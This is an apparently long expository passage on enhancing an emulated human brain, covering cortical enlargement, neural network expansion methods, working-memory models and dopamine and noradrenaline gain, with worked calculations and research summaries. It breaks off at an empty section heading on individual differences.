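It is tempting to turn the correlation into a forecast. Brain volume has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 10 per cent, and IQ has one of 15 points. With a correlation of r, a brain that is p per cent larger than average should come with an IQ that is higher by

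ΔIQ = 15 · r · p/10

If r is between 0.2 and 0.4, the predicted gain is 3 to 6 points for a brain 10 per cent larger and, if the trend continues in a straight line, 30 to 60 points for a brain twice as large. If instead each successive 10 per cent increase adds the same number of points, the predicted gain from doubling is only 22 to 44 points, because doubling is equivalent to about 7.3 such increases.

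These numbers are unreliable. Most people's brains are within 30 per cent of the average size, so the data don't cover a brain that is 100 per cent larger. The formula fails even within the normal range. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, so it predicts that men would score several points higher, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence and suggests that other features of the brain compensate for size. People with large brains have also had their extra neurons since early childhood, and those neurons took part in everything they learned, whereas neurons added to an adult emulation would have played no part in its earlier learning.

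Comparisons between species are just as hard to interpret. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who measures neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue and counting the nuclei, estimates that the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, nearly twice as many as a gorilla's. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but almost all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about 5.6 billion. These figures suggest that the number of cortical neurons matters more for intelligence than total brain size does.

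Whales may be an exception. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. They based this on samples from thin slices of tissue, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that whales probably have far fewer cortical neurons. Pilot whales may also be more intelligent than we can tell, since they have no hands to build things with. But if the count is right, having more cortical neurons than humans does not guarantee human abilities, let alone greater ones.

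### Enlarging a network without changing its behaviour

An added neuron needs inputs to respond to and outputs that affect the rest of the brain. It must not upset the balance between excitation and inhibition, and it needs experience before it can do anything useful. Engineers who enlarge artificial neural networks face similar problems and have an elegant way to start.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, enlarged a trained network by duplicating its units. The duplicate gets the same inputs at the same strengths, so its activity, h, always equals that of the original. If the original unit acted on the next one with strength f, the engineer gives each copy a strength of f/2. The next unit then receives

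(f/2)·h + (f/2)·h = f·h

which is what it received before. The enlarged network therefore works as well as the old one straight away, and further training can give the copies different functions. When Chen and colleagues tried this on a program that classifies images, it became as accurate as a network trained from scratch at the larger size, but did so sooner.

However, exact copies can stay identical as they learn, because they have the same inputs and the same effects. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a "symmetry lock" in *SPARKLING*. Chen and colleagues break it by adding small random differences. Yu and colleagues reset the training program's record of recent changes for the new units only, and temporarily let those units learn faster.

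Yu and colleagues enlarged a language model halfway through its training, roughly tripling the number of connection strengths it used at any moment. The enlarged model finally averaged 62.6 per cent on tests. A model that stayed small scored 57.3 per cent after training on the same amount of text, and one that was large from the start scored 60.9 per cent. But the enlarged model needed as much training after the change as before it. If the same were true of an emulated 40-year-old, the new neurons would take 40 years to train, or eight years if the emulation ran at five times normal speed. Brains learn very differently from language models, so this only illustrates how much experience new neurons might need.

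An adult brain may also be a poor starting point. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, enlarged small language models after different amounts of training. Let D₁ be the amount of training before the change and D₂ the amount after it. They found that the model's error, L, followed

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

where the other letters are positive constants. More early training gives the enlarged model a better start, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so later training helps less. If brains behave similarly, an emulation of an experienced adult would gain less from new neurons than an emulation of a child.

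Brains are full of feedback, in which signals return to the neurons that sent them. The duplication method can handle feedback if the engineer also halves the strength of the connections between duplicated neurons. Each neuron then receives the same total input as before, however often signals circulate. *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning* (2018) applied the method to artificial networks with such loops.

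But feedback does make mistakes dangerous. In the simple model of excitation and inhibition, with strengths of 4 and 3.5, a network's activity was twice its input. Suppose an engineer duplicates every neuron and forgets to halve the outputs. Both strengths double, to 8 and 7, and the model gives

r = I / (1 − 8 + 7) = I / 0

Activity grows without limit, even though the ratio of excitation to inhibition has not changed.

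Spikes cause further trouble. Chance events, such as a synapse failing to release its chemical, will soon make two identical neurons fire at different times. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and one spike from the original neuron was just enough. Two half-strength spikes that arrive together still make it fire. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, and the voltage leaks away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the voltage reaches only

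5 · e^(−1) + 5 ≈ 6.8 millivolts

and the neuron stays silent.

Most real synapses are much weaker than this, so cortical neurons tend to fire when many inputs coincide. With K independent inputs of strength J, the average input is proportional to JK, and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is proportional to J²K. Duplication doubles K and halves J, so the average stays the same, but the variance halves once the copies fire independently. If we ignore the reset after each spike, a neuron whose voltage averages 10 millivolts below its threshold, with a standard deviation of 5 millivolts, is above the threshold about 2.3 per cent of the time. Halving the variance reduces this to about 0.23 per cent. The cortex could therefore go quiet as the copies become different enough to be useful.

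An engineer could try to preserve the fluctuations by dividing each strength by √2 instead of 2, but this strengthens the feedback. *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping* (van Albada, Helias and Diesmann, 2015) describes a simulated network that grew from 10,000 to 50,000 inhibitory neurons, with five times as many inputs per neuron. Large oscillations appeared when the modellers divided the strengths by √5. When they divided by 5 and added outside noise to replace the lost fluctuations, the network kept its original pattern of activity. Synapses between living neurons may weaken by an intermediate amount. *Empirical scaling laws in balanced networks with conductance-based synapses* (2026) cites measurements in which synaptic strength was proportional to N^(−0.59), where N is the number of neurons. Doubling N would then reduce the strength to about 66 per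 cent of its original value, between the 50 per cent from dividing by 2 and the 71 per cent from dividing by √2.

A simpler solution may be for each neuron to take its input from just one member of each duplicated pair, chosen at random, at full strength. Each neuron would then have as many inputs as before, at the same strength, so both the average and the fluctuations would stay the same. This would also save memory. If the engineer duplicates the whole cortex, the halving method quadruples the number of synapses, because twice as many neurons each have twice as many inputs, while random choice only doubles it. The choice has to mix the two sets of copies, though, because if each set connected only to itself, the result would be two separate cortices of normal size.

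Learning also breaks the equivalence. In the plain timing rule, a well-timed pair of spikes strengthens a synapse by an amount that depends on A₊ but not on the synapse's current strength. Two half-strength synapses would each gain this full amount, so together they would change twice as much as the synapse they replaced. The enlarged emulation would behave normally at first but learn twice as fast at these connections, which could damage old memories. The engineer would also have to halve A₊ at these connections.

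### Extra brain tissue in animals

Biologists have added human brain tissue to animals. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew small balls of human cortical tissue, called organoids, from stem cells and placed them in the brains of newborn rats whose weakened immune systems would not reject them. The grafts grew ninefold in three months. Rat neurons connected to them, and the human neurons sent axons across much of the rats' brains.

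When the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, about 54 per cent of the human neurons they tested fired more. They also trained nine rats to lick for water whenever blue light activated the human neurons in the graft. After 15 days, eight had learned to do so, but none of nine control rats, whose grafts did not react to light, had.

New tissue can therefore gain working inputs and outputs in a young brain, and perhaps in an older one. In *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice*, human tissue in the brains of adult mice responded to visual stimuli. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* describes grafted neurons in adult mice that responded selectively to flashes and striped patterns.

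These connections do not show that the tissue made the animals cleverer. Revah and colleagues found no harm to the rats' memory or movement, but reported no improvement either. The grafts had no clear layers and few inhibitory neurons. Their cells fired in bursts of about half a second, and about 73 per cent of the recorded cells joined each burst. The bursts could be a normal stage of development or a result of too little inhibition. Duplicating an emulation's existing cortical neurons would preserve the layers and the proportion of inhibitory cells, so it might avoid this problem.

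The best-known gain in learning from grafted human cells came from glia rather than neurons. Glia support neurons and help regulate synapses. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues gave newborn mice human cells that develop into glia. The mice grew up to learn faster than normal mice on several tests, and their synapses strengthened more easily. Mice that received mouse glia did not improve. The gain looks more like a result of increased plasticity than of increased size. It also suggests that an emulation without glia may lack something that human learning depends on.

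Other researchers have used genes to make the cortex grow larger. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans, increases the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmosets (small monkeys), and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies for ethical reasons, so they could not test the monkeys' behaviour. Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) raised mice with the gene to adulthood. The mice had a larger cortex and more neurons in its upper layers. They adapted better when they had to change what they had learned, and they were less anxious.

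Debra Silver and colleagues (2025) gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene involved in brain growth. The mice developed a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons, and activity in different regions of the cortex became more independent. These animals are the best evidence that a larger cortex can work. But their brains grew and learned with the extra neurons in place, so the results are a better guide to emulating a child and letting it grow than to enlarging an adult's brain. The genes may also have affected behaviour in ways unrelated to the number of neurons.

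### How an enlargement could fail

Faster brain growth in people sometimes accompanies autism. Heather Hazlett and colleagues (2017) scanned infants who had an autistic older sibling. In those later diagnosed with autism, the surface of the cortex grew unusually fast between 6 and 12 months of age, as did the whole brain in the second year. Eric Courchesne and colleagues (2011) counted 67 per cent more neurons in the prefrontal cortex of seven boys with autism than in six boys without it. The sample was very small, and many autistic people have brains of ordinary size. We also do not know whether the extra neurons caused the boys' autism or whether both had some other cause.

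Mutations in *PTEN*, a gene that restrains cell growth, provide stronger evidence of causation. People with one faulty copy often have very large heads, and some have autism, intellectual disability or seizures. In 2006 Chang-Hyuk Kwon and colleagues deleted the gene from some of the neurons in mice. The neurons grew too large, and the mice interacted less with other mice and had seizures. But these neurons were abnormal. An engineer could add neurons of normal size to an emulation, which would probably be less dangerous than *PTEN* disorders suggest.

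Some disadvantages of a large brain might disappear on a computer. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume* reports that people with Parkinson's disease tend to have larger skull volumes, and that genes for greater volume may raise the risk of the disease. *Genetic variants for head size share genes and pathways with cancer* finds that many genes affecting head size are also involved in cancer. Simulated neurons cannot become cancerous, and an engineer would not have to simulate the cell death that causes Parkinson's.

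Seizures would remain a risk, but an engineer might be able to predict them. In the simple model, the 10 per cent rise in excitation that makes activity five times as high also makes any extra activity take five times as long to fade. After each change, the engineer could briefly stimulate part of a test copy and measure how long the extra activity lasted. If it took much longer to fade than before, the network would be close to a seizure.

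Idle tissue would be harder to notice. In *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion*, Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues (2025) doubled the size of small networks that recognize handwritten digits. With standard methods of adding units, up to 93 per cent of the new ones had stopped responding to any image after five passes through the training data. In this type of network, a silent unit cannot recover. When the researchers added a little of the established neighbours' connection strengths to each new unit's own, none fell silent. Biological neurons may recover better, because many become more excitable after long silence, but emulated neurons would do this only if the emulation's update rules included the mechanism.

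To check for idle tissue, an engineer could merge each duplicated pair back into one neuron in a saved copy of the enlarged emulation. If the copy did just as well on tests, the extra neurons were contributing nothing. Idle neurons are harmless in themselves, but they could make an enlargement look safer than it is. An emulation that did not use its new neurons would pass every test of memory and character, and side effects might appear only months later, when it began to use them. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) similarly warns that a network's behaviour just after enlargement is a poor predictor of how well it will learn later.

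Once the new neurons start learning, they could disrupt old skills. A duplicated neuron shares its original job with its partner, so teaching either one something new can make the pair worse at that job. An emulation that learned chemistry quickly might become worse at the piano, and a chemistry exam would not reveal the loss. In some experiments, Liew and Kato filled a quarter of a model's new training material with the kind of text it had trained on earlier, a common way to reduce forgetting. An emulation could likewise keep practising its old skills while it learned new ones.

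Even a well-trained addition might have trouble communicating with the rest of the brain. The largest bundle of axons between the two halves of the cortex contains about 200 million fibres, roughly one for every 80 cortical neurons. Doubling the neurons but not the fibres would leave one fibre for every 160 neurons. Duplicating the fibres is easy in software, but each fibre and its copy would carry the same signal until learning made their signals differ, and the receiving neurons would then have to learn what the difference meant. An emulation with this problem might improve at tasks that depend mainly on one region, such as recognizing shapes, but not at tasks that combine several abilities.

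An engineer could reduce all these risks by enlarging the cortex in small steps, with months or years of learning and testing between them. Yu and colleagues doubled the width of part of a language model twice in succession, and the method still worked. For an emulation, a first step of 10 per cent would probably add a few IQ points at most, but it would keep the cortex within the normal human range. Three such steps would make the cortex about a third larger. If it started at average size, it would then be larger than almost anyone's, and studies of ordinary people would no longer be much help in predicting the next step's effects.

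## Enlarging working memory

Extra cortex might enlarge working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once, but an engineer could also try to enlarge it directly. Working memory is an attractive target because its capacity is so small and because people with more of it tend to reason better. Psychologists still disagree about what limits it, though, and the engineer would need to change something different under each theory.

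### How much people can hold

In the oldest test, digit span, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. Repeating it backwards is harder, because the person has to rearrange the digits as well as store them. Many newer tests use pictures. A screen briefly shows N coloured squares, goes blank for about a second and then shows one of the squares again, sometimes in a new colour. Suppose the person remembers K of the squares. The chance that the test square is one of them is K/N, and if it isn't, the person guesses "changed" with probability g. The share of real changes that the person reports, H, and the share of false alarms, F, are then

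H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting F from H gives

K = N(H − F)

Someone who sees six squares, reports 70 per cent of the changes and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time can hold 6 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 3.6 squares in working memory.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan's review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) put the limit lower, at three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. The digits 1, 0, 6 and 6 are one chunk for anyone who knows the date of the Norman Conquest. Silent rehearsal also raises scores. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair they had learned together.

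The number of items a person can hold in memory also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives typical spans of about eight digits, six words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Doubling an emulation's digit span might therefore not improve its memory for shapes.

### Does capacity cause better reasoning?

In 2005 Michael Kane and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 3,100 young adults and found a typical correlation of 0.72 between working memory capacity and reasoning ability. The same year, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues put the correlation with general intelligence at only 0.48. Even the lower figure is twice the correlation between brain volume and IQ.

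But skill at selecting what to remember could improve both scores. In 2005 Edward Vogel and colleagues recorded brain activity while people tried to remember some coloured bars and ignore others. People with low capacity stored many of the bars they were supposed to ignore. Their problem was partly poor selection, which extra storage would not have fixed.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports a more direct test, in which people solved reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. Occupying the part of working memory that directs attention explained about 15 per cent of the variation in puzzle scores, compared with about 40 per cent for memory tests. So reasoning depends on working memory, but also on much else.

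Training is another way to look for a causal link. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 training studies in 2016. Trained people scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than controls on the tasks they had practised and 0.3 higher on other working memory tasks. On tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic, the gain was below 0.1. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* summarises a later analysis by Giovanni Sala and colleagues, which pooled earlier meta-analyses and reached a similar conclusion.

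Training may mostly teach tricks rather than enlarge working memory. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who raised his digit span from 7 to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. He was a runner and coded the digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about 6. The failure of training is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an engineer changed the mechanism that sets the limit.

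### Slowing the rhythm

In 1995 John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that the items in working memory take turns. The neurons that represent one item fire together, inhibition silences them, and the neurons for the next item fire about 25 milliseconds later. Each turn takes one cycle of a fast rhythm, gamma, at about 40 cycles a second. The whole list repeats with each cycle of the slower theta rhythm, at about 6 cycles a second. The number of items that fit is

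C = f_gamma / f_theta = 40/6 ≈ 6.7

or six to seven. The theory also fits an old finding about searching memory. As *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* notes, checking whether something was on a list takes about 35 milliseconds longer for each extra item, which is within the range of gamma cycles.

To double the capacity, an engineer could slow theta to 3 cycles a second, but this would alter more than the number of items. In Lisman and Idiart's model, a neuron that has just fired slowly becomes more excitable, which prepares it to fire again in the next theta cycle. Its extra excitability t milliseconds after firing, as a share of the maximum, is

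E = (t/200) · e^(1 − t/200)

An item's excitability peaks 200 milliseconds after it fires. A normal theta cycle lasts 167 milliseconds, so excitability is still rising when the next cycle begins. The first item's has been rising the longest, so that item fires first again and the list keeps its order. At 3 cycles a second, the next cycle begins after 333 milliseconds. The first item's excitability has by then fallen to 86 per cent of its peak, while that of the sixth, which fired 208 milliseconds before the new cycle, is almost exactly at its peak. The sixth item would therefore tend to fire first. The emulation might hold 13 digits but repeat them in the wrong order, unless the engineer also slowed the build-up of excitability.

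Learning would change as well. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the timing rule for synapses slightly strengthens the connection from each item to the next every time the list repeats. If the list repeats half as often, these connections strengthen half as fast. Doubling the speed of gamma would make room for the same number of items but have the opposite effect on learning, because neighbouring items would fire closer together. This table counts only the strengthening part of the rule:

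| Theta and gamma, cycles per second | Items that fit | Time before an item repeats | Gap between neighbouring items | Strengthening per second, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 40 | 6.7 | 167 ms | 25 ms | 1 |
| 3 and 40 | 13.3 | 333 ms | 25 ms | 0.5 |
| 6 and 80 | 13.3 | 167 ms | 12.5 ms | 1.9 |

Faster gamma would also leave inhibition less time to silence one item before the next began, so neighbouring items might blur together.

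Theta has other functions too. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* explains that in the hippocampus, which helps form memories of events and places, cells that represent successive locations on a route fire in order within each theta cycle. Slowing theta there could disturb an emulation's memory for places, and slowing it only in other regions would put them out of sync with the hippocampus. Running the whole emulation faster avoids both problems, but it speeds up the two rhythms equally, so capacity stays the same.

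Several laboratories have tried to slow theta in people by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. Vosskuhl, Huster and Herrmann (2015), in *Increase in short-term memory capacity induced by down-regulating individual theta frequency*, gave the current to 17 people and a sham treatment to 16. They chose each person's frequency to make room for one more item. For example, someone with a theta rhythm of 7 cycles a second and a gamma rhythm of 42 has room for six items, so they would receive a current at 6 cycles a second to make room for seven. During stimulation, the treated group repeated longer lists of digits than the sham group, but did no better at repeating digits backwards or continually updating a list of letters.

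The current might have helped by making theta stronger rather than slower, so Wolinski and colleagues (2018) compared two speeds in *The speed of parietal theta frequency drives visuospatial working memory capacity*. Stimulation at 4 cycles a second raised visual capacity, and stimulation at 7 lowered it. But in *Modulation of Visual Working Memory Performance via Different Theta Frequency Stimulations*, the slower current made memories more precise without increasing their number. *The Effects of Theta and Gamma tACS on Working Memory and Electrophysiology* reports no significant overall effect of theta stimulation. *Comparison of transcranial brain stimulation approaches* found a benefit from stimulating the prefrontal cortex but none from stimulating the parietal cortex.

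Evidence from recordings inside the brain is equally mixed. *Serial representation of items during working memory maintenance at letter-selective cortical sites* found signs that the brain represents letters one after another, in the order people saw them. But *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* found that the timing of gamma cycles shifts from one theta cycle to the next, so they are unlikely to form fixed slots. Theta may well influence working memory, but the simple ratio can't be relied on to predict how many items an altered emulation could hold.

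### Competition, interference and shared resources

Edin, Klingberg and colleagues (2009), in *Mechanism for top-down control of working memory capacity*, explain the limit by competition. Neurons that represent an item excite one another, so their activity continues after the item disappears, but they also inhibit the neurons for other items. In a simplified version, a pattern has a surplus of excitation, a, receives extra excitation, P, from the prefrontal cortex, and loses b for each of the n active patterns. It survives if

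a + P − bn > 0, or n < (a + P)/b

With a = 4.5, b = 1 and P = 0, four patterns survive. Raising P to 2 increases the number to six, and halving b instead increases it to eight. In the full model, realistic values gave a limit of two to seven items without help from the prefrontal cortex. A brain-imaging experiment confirmed the model's predictions.

An engineer could therefore strengthen the prefrontal signal or weaken the inhibition. Either change would also make it easier for stray activity to sustain itself, so the emulation might "remember" things it had never seen. A larger change could cause a seizure.

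Another way to sustain more patterns is to let recently active synapses become stronger for a few seconds. *Holding Multiple Items in Short Term Memory* found that this greatly increased the capacity of a model network. But the strengthening can outlast the task. Kilpatrick (2018), in *Synaptic mechanisms of interference in working memory*, used the same kind of strengthening to explain why people's memory of a location shifts towards the location they saw on the previous trial. Increasing it might let an emulation hold more items but also make each answer depend more on the last problem.

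Bouchacourt and Buschman (2018), in *A flexible model of working memory*, attribute the limit to interference in a shared pool of neurons. Their model has eight sensory networks of 512 neurons each, all connected at random to one pool of 1,024. Activity circulates between a sensory network and the pool, so the model can hold something new without learning it first. But each extra item increases the inhibition on neurons that represent the others. In one simulated trial with seven items, the model retained only four. They tried different strengths of excitation, but none removed the limit without also creating false memories. They see the limit as a trade-off for being able to hold anything in mind. Adam and Serences (2019), in *Working Memory*, point out that if the pool is shared, even different kinds of features, such as a colour and an orientation, should interfere.

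On this account, an engineer would add neurons to the pool. The signal for one item grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, M, while random interference from the n − 1 other items grows roughly as √(M(n − 1)), so the ratio of signal to interference is proportional to √(M/(n − 1)). If M doubled, the ratio would be the same with six other items as it was with three, so capacity would rise from four items to seven. Exact copies of existing neurons would not help, because they would double both the signal and the interference. The new neurons would need different random connections, and the engineer would have to keep inhibition from rising with each extra item. Giving words, faces and places separate pools would reduce interference between them, but the emulation might then find it harder to hold unfamiliar combinations.

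Paul Bays and Masud Husain argued in 2008 that people divide a limited working-memory resource among all the items they hold, rather than storing them in slots, so each memory becomes less precise as the number of items rises. If precision is proportional to n^(−0.75), where n is the number of items, each of four items is about 35 per cent as precise as a single item would be, and each of eight about 21 per cent. To hold eight items as precisely as it now holds four, an emulation would need twice the resource.

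The evidence does not clearly favour either slots or a resource. A theory with two or three slots predicts that errors level off once every slot is full. In Schneegans and Bays's *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory* (2016), people pointed to remembered locations, and their errors kept growing from one item to eight. Adam and Serences, however, cite experiments in which people seemed to guess at random about some items in large displays, as if they had completely forgotten those items. Bouchacourt and Buschman's model can produce both results, because the memory of an item becomes less precise and then disappears when its activity falls too low.

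If working memory depends on a limited resource, it is unclear why people cannot use more of it when they need to. According to Neuroscience News' *Working Memory May be More Flexible than Previously Thought*, Ronald van den Berg and Wei Ji Ma think the brain balances accuracy against the amount of neural activity it uses. More electricity alone would not help an emulation whose circuits still limited their activity in this way, so the engineer would have to change that balance. But the theory suggests that people should remember more when accuracy matters more to them, and *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* found no improvement when money was at stake.

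Any gain in basic capacity might be worth more than it seems, because people can also put chunks inside larger chunks. In a model by Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026), in *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, a network that can keep only four groups of neurons active can still store eight items. To recall one pair, it activates the two items in that pair, one group that stands for the neighbouring pair, and one that stands for the other four items. With a basic capacity of C, the most it can store is

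M = 2^(C − 1)

Raising C from four to five would therefore double the maximum from eight to 16. This maximum applies only to perfectly organised material, not to a random list. The modellers built in much of the necessary wiring by hand, and the journal judged the model's biological basis incomplete.

### Could a small capacity be useful?

Under the evolutionary optimality challenge, anyone who wants to enlarge working memory should ask why people did not evolve a larger one. Some psychologists have answered that a small one works better.

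In 1972 David Dirlam calculated the best chunk size for searching a large memory. Suppose S items form a tree with k branches at every level, and a person checks branches one at a time until reaching the right one. The average number of checks is

T = (k + 1)/2 · ln S / ln k

which is lowest when k is about 3.6. Finding one item among 1,000 takes 12.5 checks on average with four branches at each level, and 15 with eight.

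James MacGregor asked in 1987 how long a list must be before grouping saves time. A search through n ungrouped items takes (n + 1)/2 checks on average. If the items are split into √n groups of √n, finding the group and then the item takes √n + 1 checks on average. Grouping is therefore faster once n exceeds about 5.8, or 4 if the person always checks every item before answering.

Both results are close to the human limit, but they assume that people search one item at a time. They also describe the best way to group items, and a mind with room for 12 could still group them in fours. At most, they explain why a larger working memory might have brought our ancestors little benefit.

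Yaakov Kareev argued that small samples make correlations easier to notice, because slightly more than half of them show a stronger correlation than really exists. In 1997 Kareev and colleagues reported that people with smaller working memories perceived correlations as stronger. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that small samples also produce false patterns, which is a strong objection wherever false alarms matter. If two quantities are unrelated, a sample of seven observations will show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a sample of 14.

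In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some of which had clauses inside other clauses. The network failed when it saw the full range of sentences from the start with its memory intact, but succeeded when Elman first erased its memory after every three or four words and then gradually let it remember more. The limited memory seemed to help by making the network learn simple patterns first.

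Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the advantage. Their networks learned well from complex sentences, and starting with simple ones often made the results worse. They suspected that Elman's networks had learned poorly because their initial connection strengths were too small. Even if Elman was right, his argument would matter mainly for an emulation of a child, because an emulation of an adult would already know a language.

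None of these arguments is a strong reason to expect harm from a modest increase. People at the upper end of the normal range tend to reason better than others, which suggests that being able to hold five chunks instead of three has no large drawback. Nobody knows whether that would still be true of 15 chunks.

### What a larger store would need

An emulation with a larger working memory would have to choose what to put in it. If it ignored distractions as poorly as some of the people in Vogel's experiment did, it might fill the extra space with irrelevant material.

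An enlarged working memory would also have to replace items when they became out of date. Soni and Frank (2024), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, model how the brain might learn to do this. In their network, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as gates that control what enters the prefrontal cortex and where it goes, and dopamine signals adjust the gates. The network learned to store several items in the same group of neurons, which let it hold more items but less precisely. Soni and Frank conclude that the limit on working memory may be computational rather than anatomical.

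Adding storage places would give the gates more to learn. There are 24 ways to assign four items to four places, but 40,320 ways to assign eight items to eight. An adult brain has had decades to learn to manage a small store, and an emulation would probably need a lot of practice with a larger one. Until then, it might behave like the people in Vosskuhl and colleagues' experiment, who could repeat more digits but were no better at rearranging them. An external store could hold long lists, but the emulation would still have to bring items into its own working memory to reason about them.

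A larger store would also need better protection from interruptions. If each item has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one, a set of four will survive intact 81 per cent of the time, but a set of 12 only 54 per cent. An engineer could make every item harder to dislodge, but that would also make it harder to replace. The emulation might then repeat 12 digits perfectly after an interruption, but keep using a number in a calculation after learning it was wrong.

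## Tuning dopamine and noradrenaline

A mind has to hold on to a goal while it works and give the goal up when circumstances change. Dopamine and noradrenaline affect both abilities. Drugs already alter the levels of these chemicals in living people, so there is more human evidence about changing them than about adding cortex.

### What the two chemicals do to neurons

Small clusters of neurons deep in the brain release both chemicals over wide areas. In 1990 David Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proposed that they change a neuron's gain, which is how steeply its output rises with its input. If x is the input, measured from the point where the neuron is half active, and G is the gain, then

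output = 1 / (1 + e^(−Gx))

At a gain of 1, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.73 and an input of −1 produces 0.27. Doubling the gain raises the first output to 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.12. Active neurons become more active and quiet ones quieter, which *Could LC-NE-Dependent Adjustment of Neural Gain Drive Functional Brain Network Reorganization?* describes as an increase in contrast.

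Too much gain destroys information. The outputs for inputs of 0.5 and 1 differ by 0.11 at a gain of 1 and by 0.15 at a gain of 2. At a gain of 10 they differ by less than 0.01, because both are almost at the maximum. High gain also strengthens feedback. In the simple model of excitation and inhibition, with strengths of 4 and 3.5, activity becomes

r = GI / (1 − 0.5G)

This is twice the input at a gain of 1 and six times the input at 1.5. At a gain of 2 it grows without limit.

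In a real brain, the effect of a modulator also depends on which receptors it reaches. According to *The role of noradrenaline in cognition and cognitive disorders*, moderate amounts of noradrenaline act mainly on alpha-2 receptors, which bind it most readily. The larger amounts released under stress also reach alpha-1 and beta receptors. Amy Arnsten, who has studied these receptors in monkeys, argues that alpha-2 receptors strengthen the connections that keep prefrontal neurons firing, and that alpha-1 receptors weaken that firing.

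Two types of receptor with opposite effects are enough to produce a peak. At a concentration c, the share of receptors occupied is c/(c + K), where K is smaller for receptors that bind more readily. Suppose K is 1 for alpha-2 and 10 for alpha-1, and the benefit is the alpha-2 share minus the alpha-1 share. The benefit is then 0.41 at a concentration of 1, rises to 0.52 at 3, and falls to 0.22 at 30. If an engineer switched off the alpha-1 receptors, the benefit would keep rising towards 1. Some peaks may therefore come from the chemistry of the receptors, and an emulation could avoid them. The peak in the gain model would remain, because it comes from the way neurons represent information.

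### Evidence for a peak

In an inverted-U response, performance rises with dose up to a peak and then falls. Research on dopamine began with the effects of having too little. In 1979, a team that included Patricia Goldman-Rakic removed dopamine from part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, which impaired their working memory about as much as removing the cortex itself would have. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* points out that the procedure also removed noradrenaline, but later experiments that blocked only D1 receptors, the most common dopamine receptors in this area, impaired working memory too.

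Susheel Vijayraghavan, Arnsten and colleagues (2007) tested what happens past the peak, when D1 receptors are stimulated too strongly. They recorded single prefrontal neurons, each of which fires most for one preferred location, while monkeys remembered where a light had flashed. They used a weak current to release a D1-stimulating drug beside each neuron. Cools and D'Esposito (2011) explain in *Inverted-U shaped dopamine actions on human working memory and cognitive control* that a low dose reduced firing for the other locations, so the neuron signalled its preferred location more clearly. A high dose suppressed firing for all locations. Neurons that were already sharply tuned gained less from the low dose, and some got worse.

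Stalter, Westendorff and Nieder (2020), however, found that stimulating D1 and D2 receptors in monkey prefrontal cortex made signals stand out better from background noise but did not sharpen tuning. Dopamine may improve prefrontal activity in more than one way.

The peak also appears in behaviour, but performance can improve very little on the way up to it. In 1994, Arnsten and colleagues found that a D1-stimulating drug improved working memory in aged monkeys, which had probably lost dopamine, but not in young ones. Bassett, Bransom and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Functionally Selective Dopamine D1 Receptor Agonists on Complex Cognitive Processes*, gave two such drugs to adult male rats that had to remember locations on a touchscreen. At the three middle doses, the rats did about as well as untreated rats or slightly worse. At the highest dose, they did clearly worse and participated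 less. These rats may already have been near the peak.

Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen (2005) based a theory of noradrenaline on recordings from the locus coeruleus, the cluster of brainstem neurons that supplies it to the cortex. When monkeys performed well, these neurons fired at a moderate steady rate, with brief bursts after important stimuli. When the steady rate was high, the bursts shrank and the monkeys became distractible. Aston-Jones and Cohen thought this state was useful because it makes an animal look for something better when its current task stops being rewarding. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* objects that their theory does not explain which events would make the neurons switch between the two states.

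### Why people respond differently

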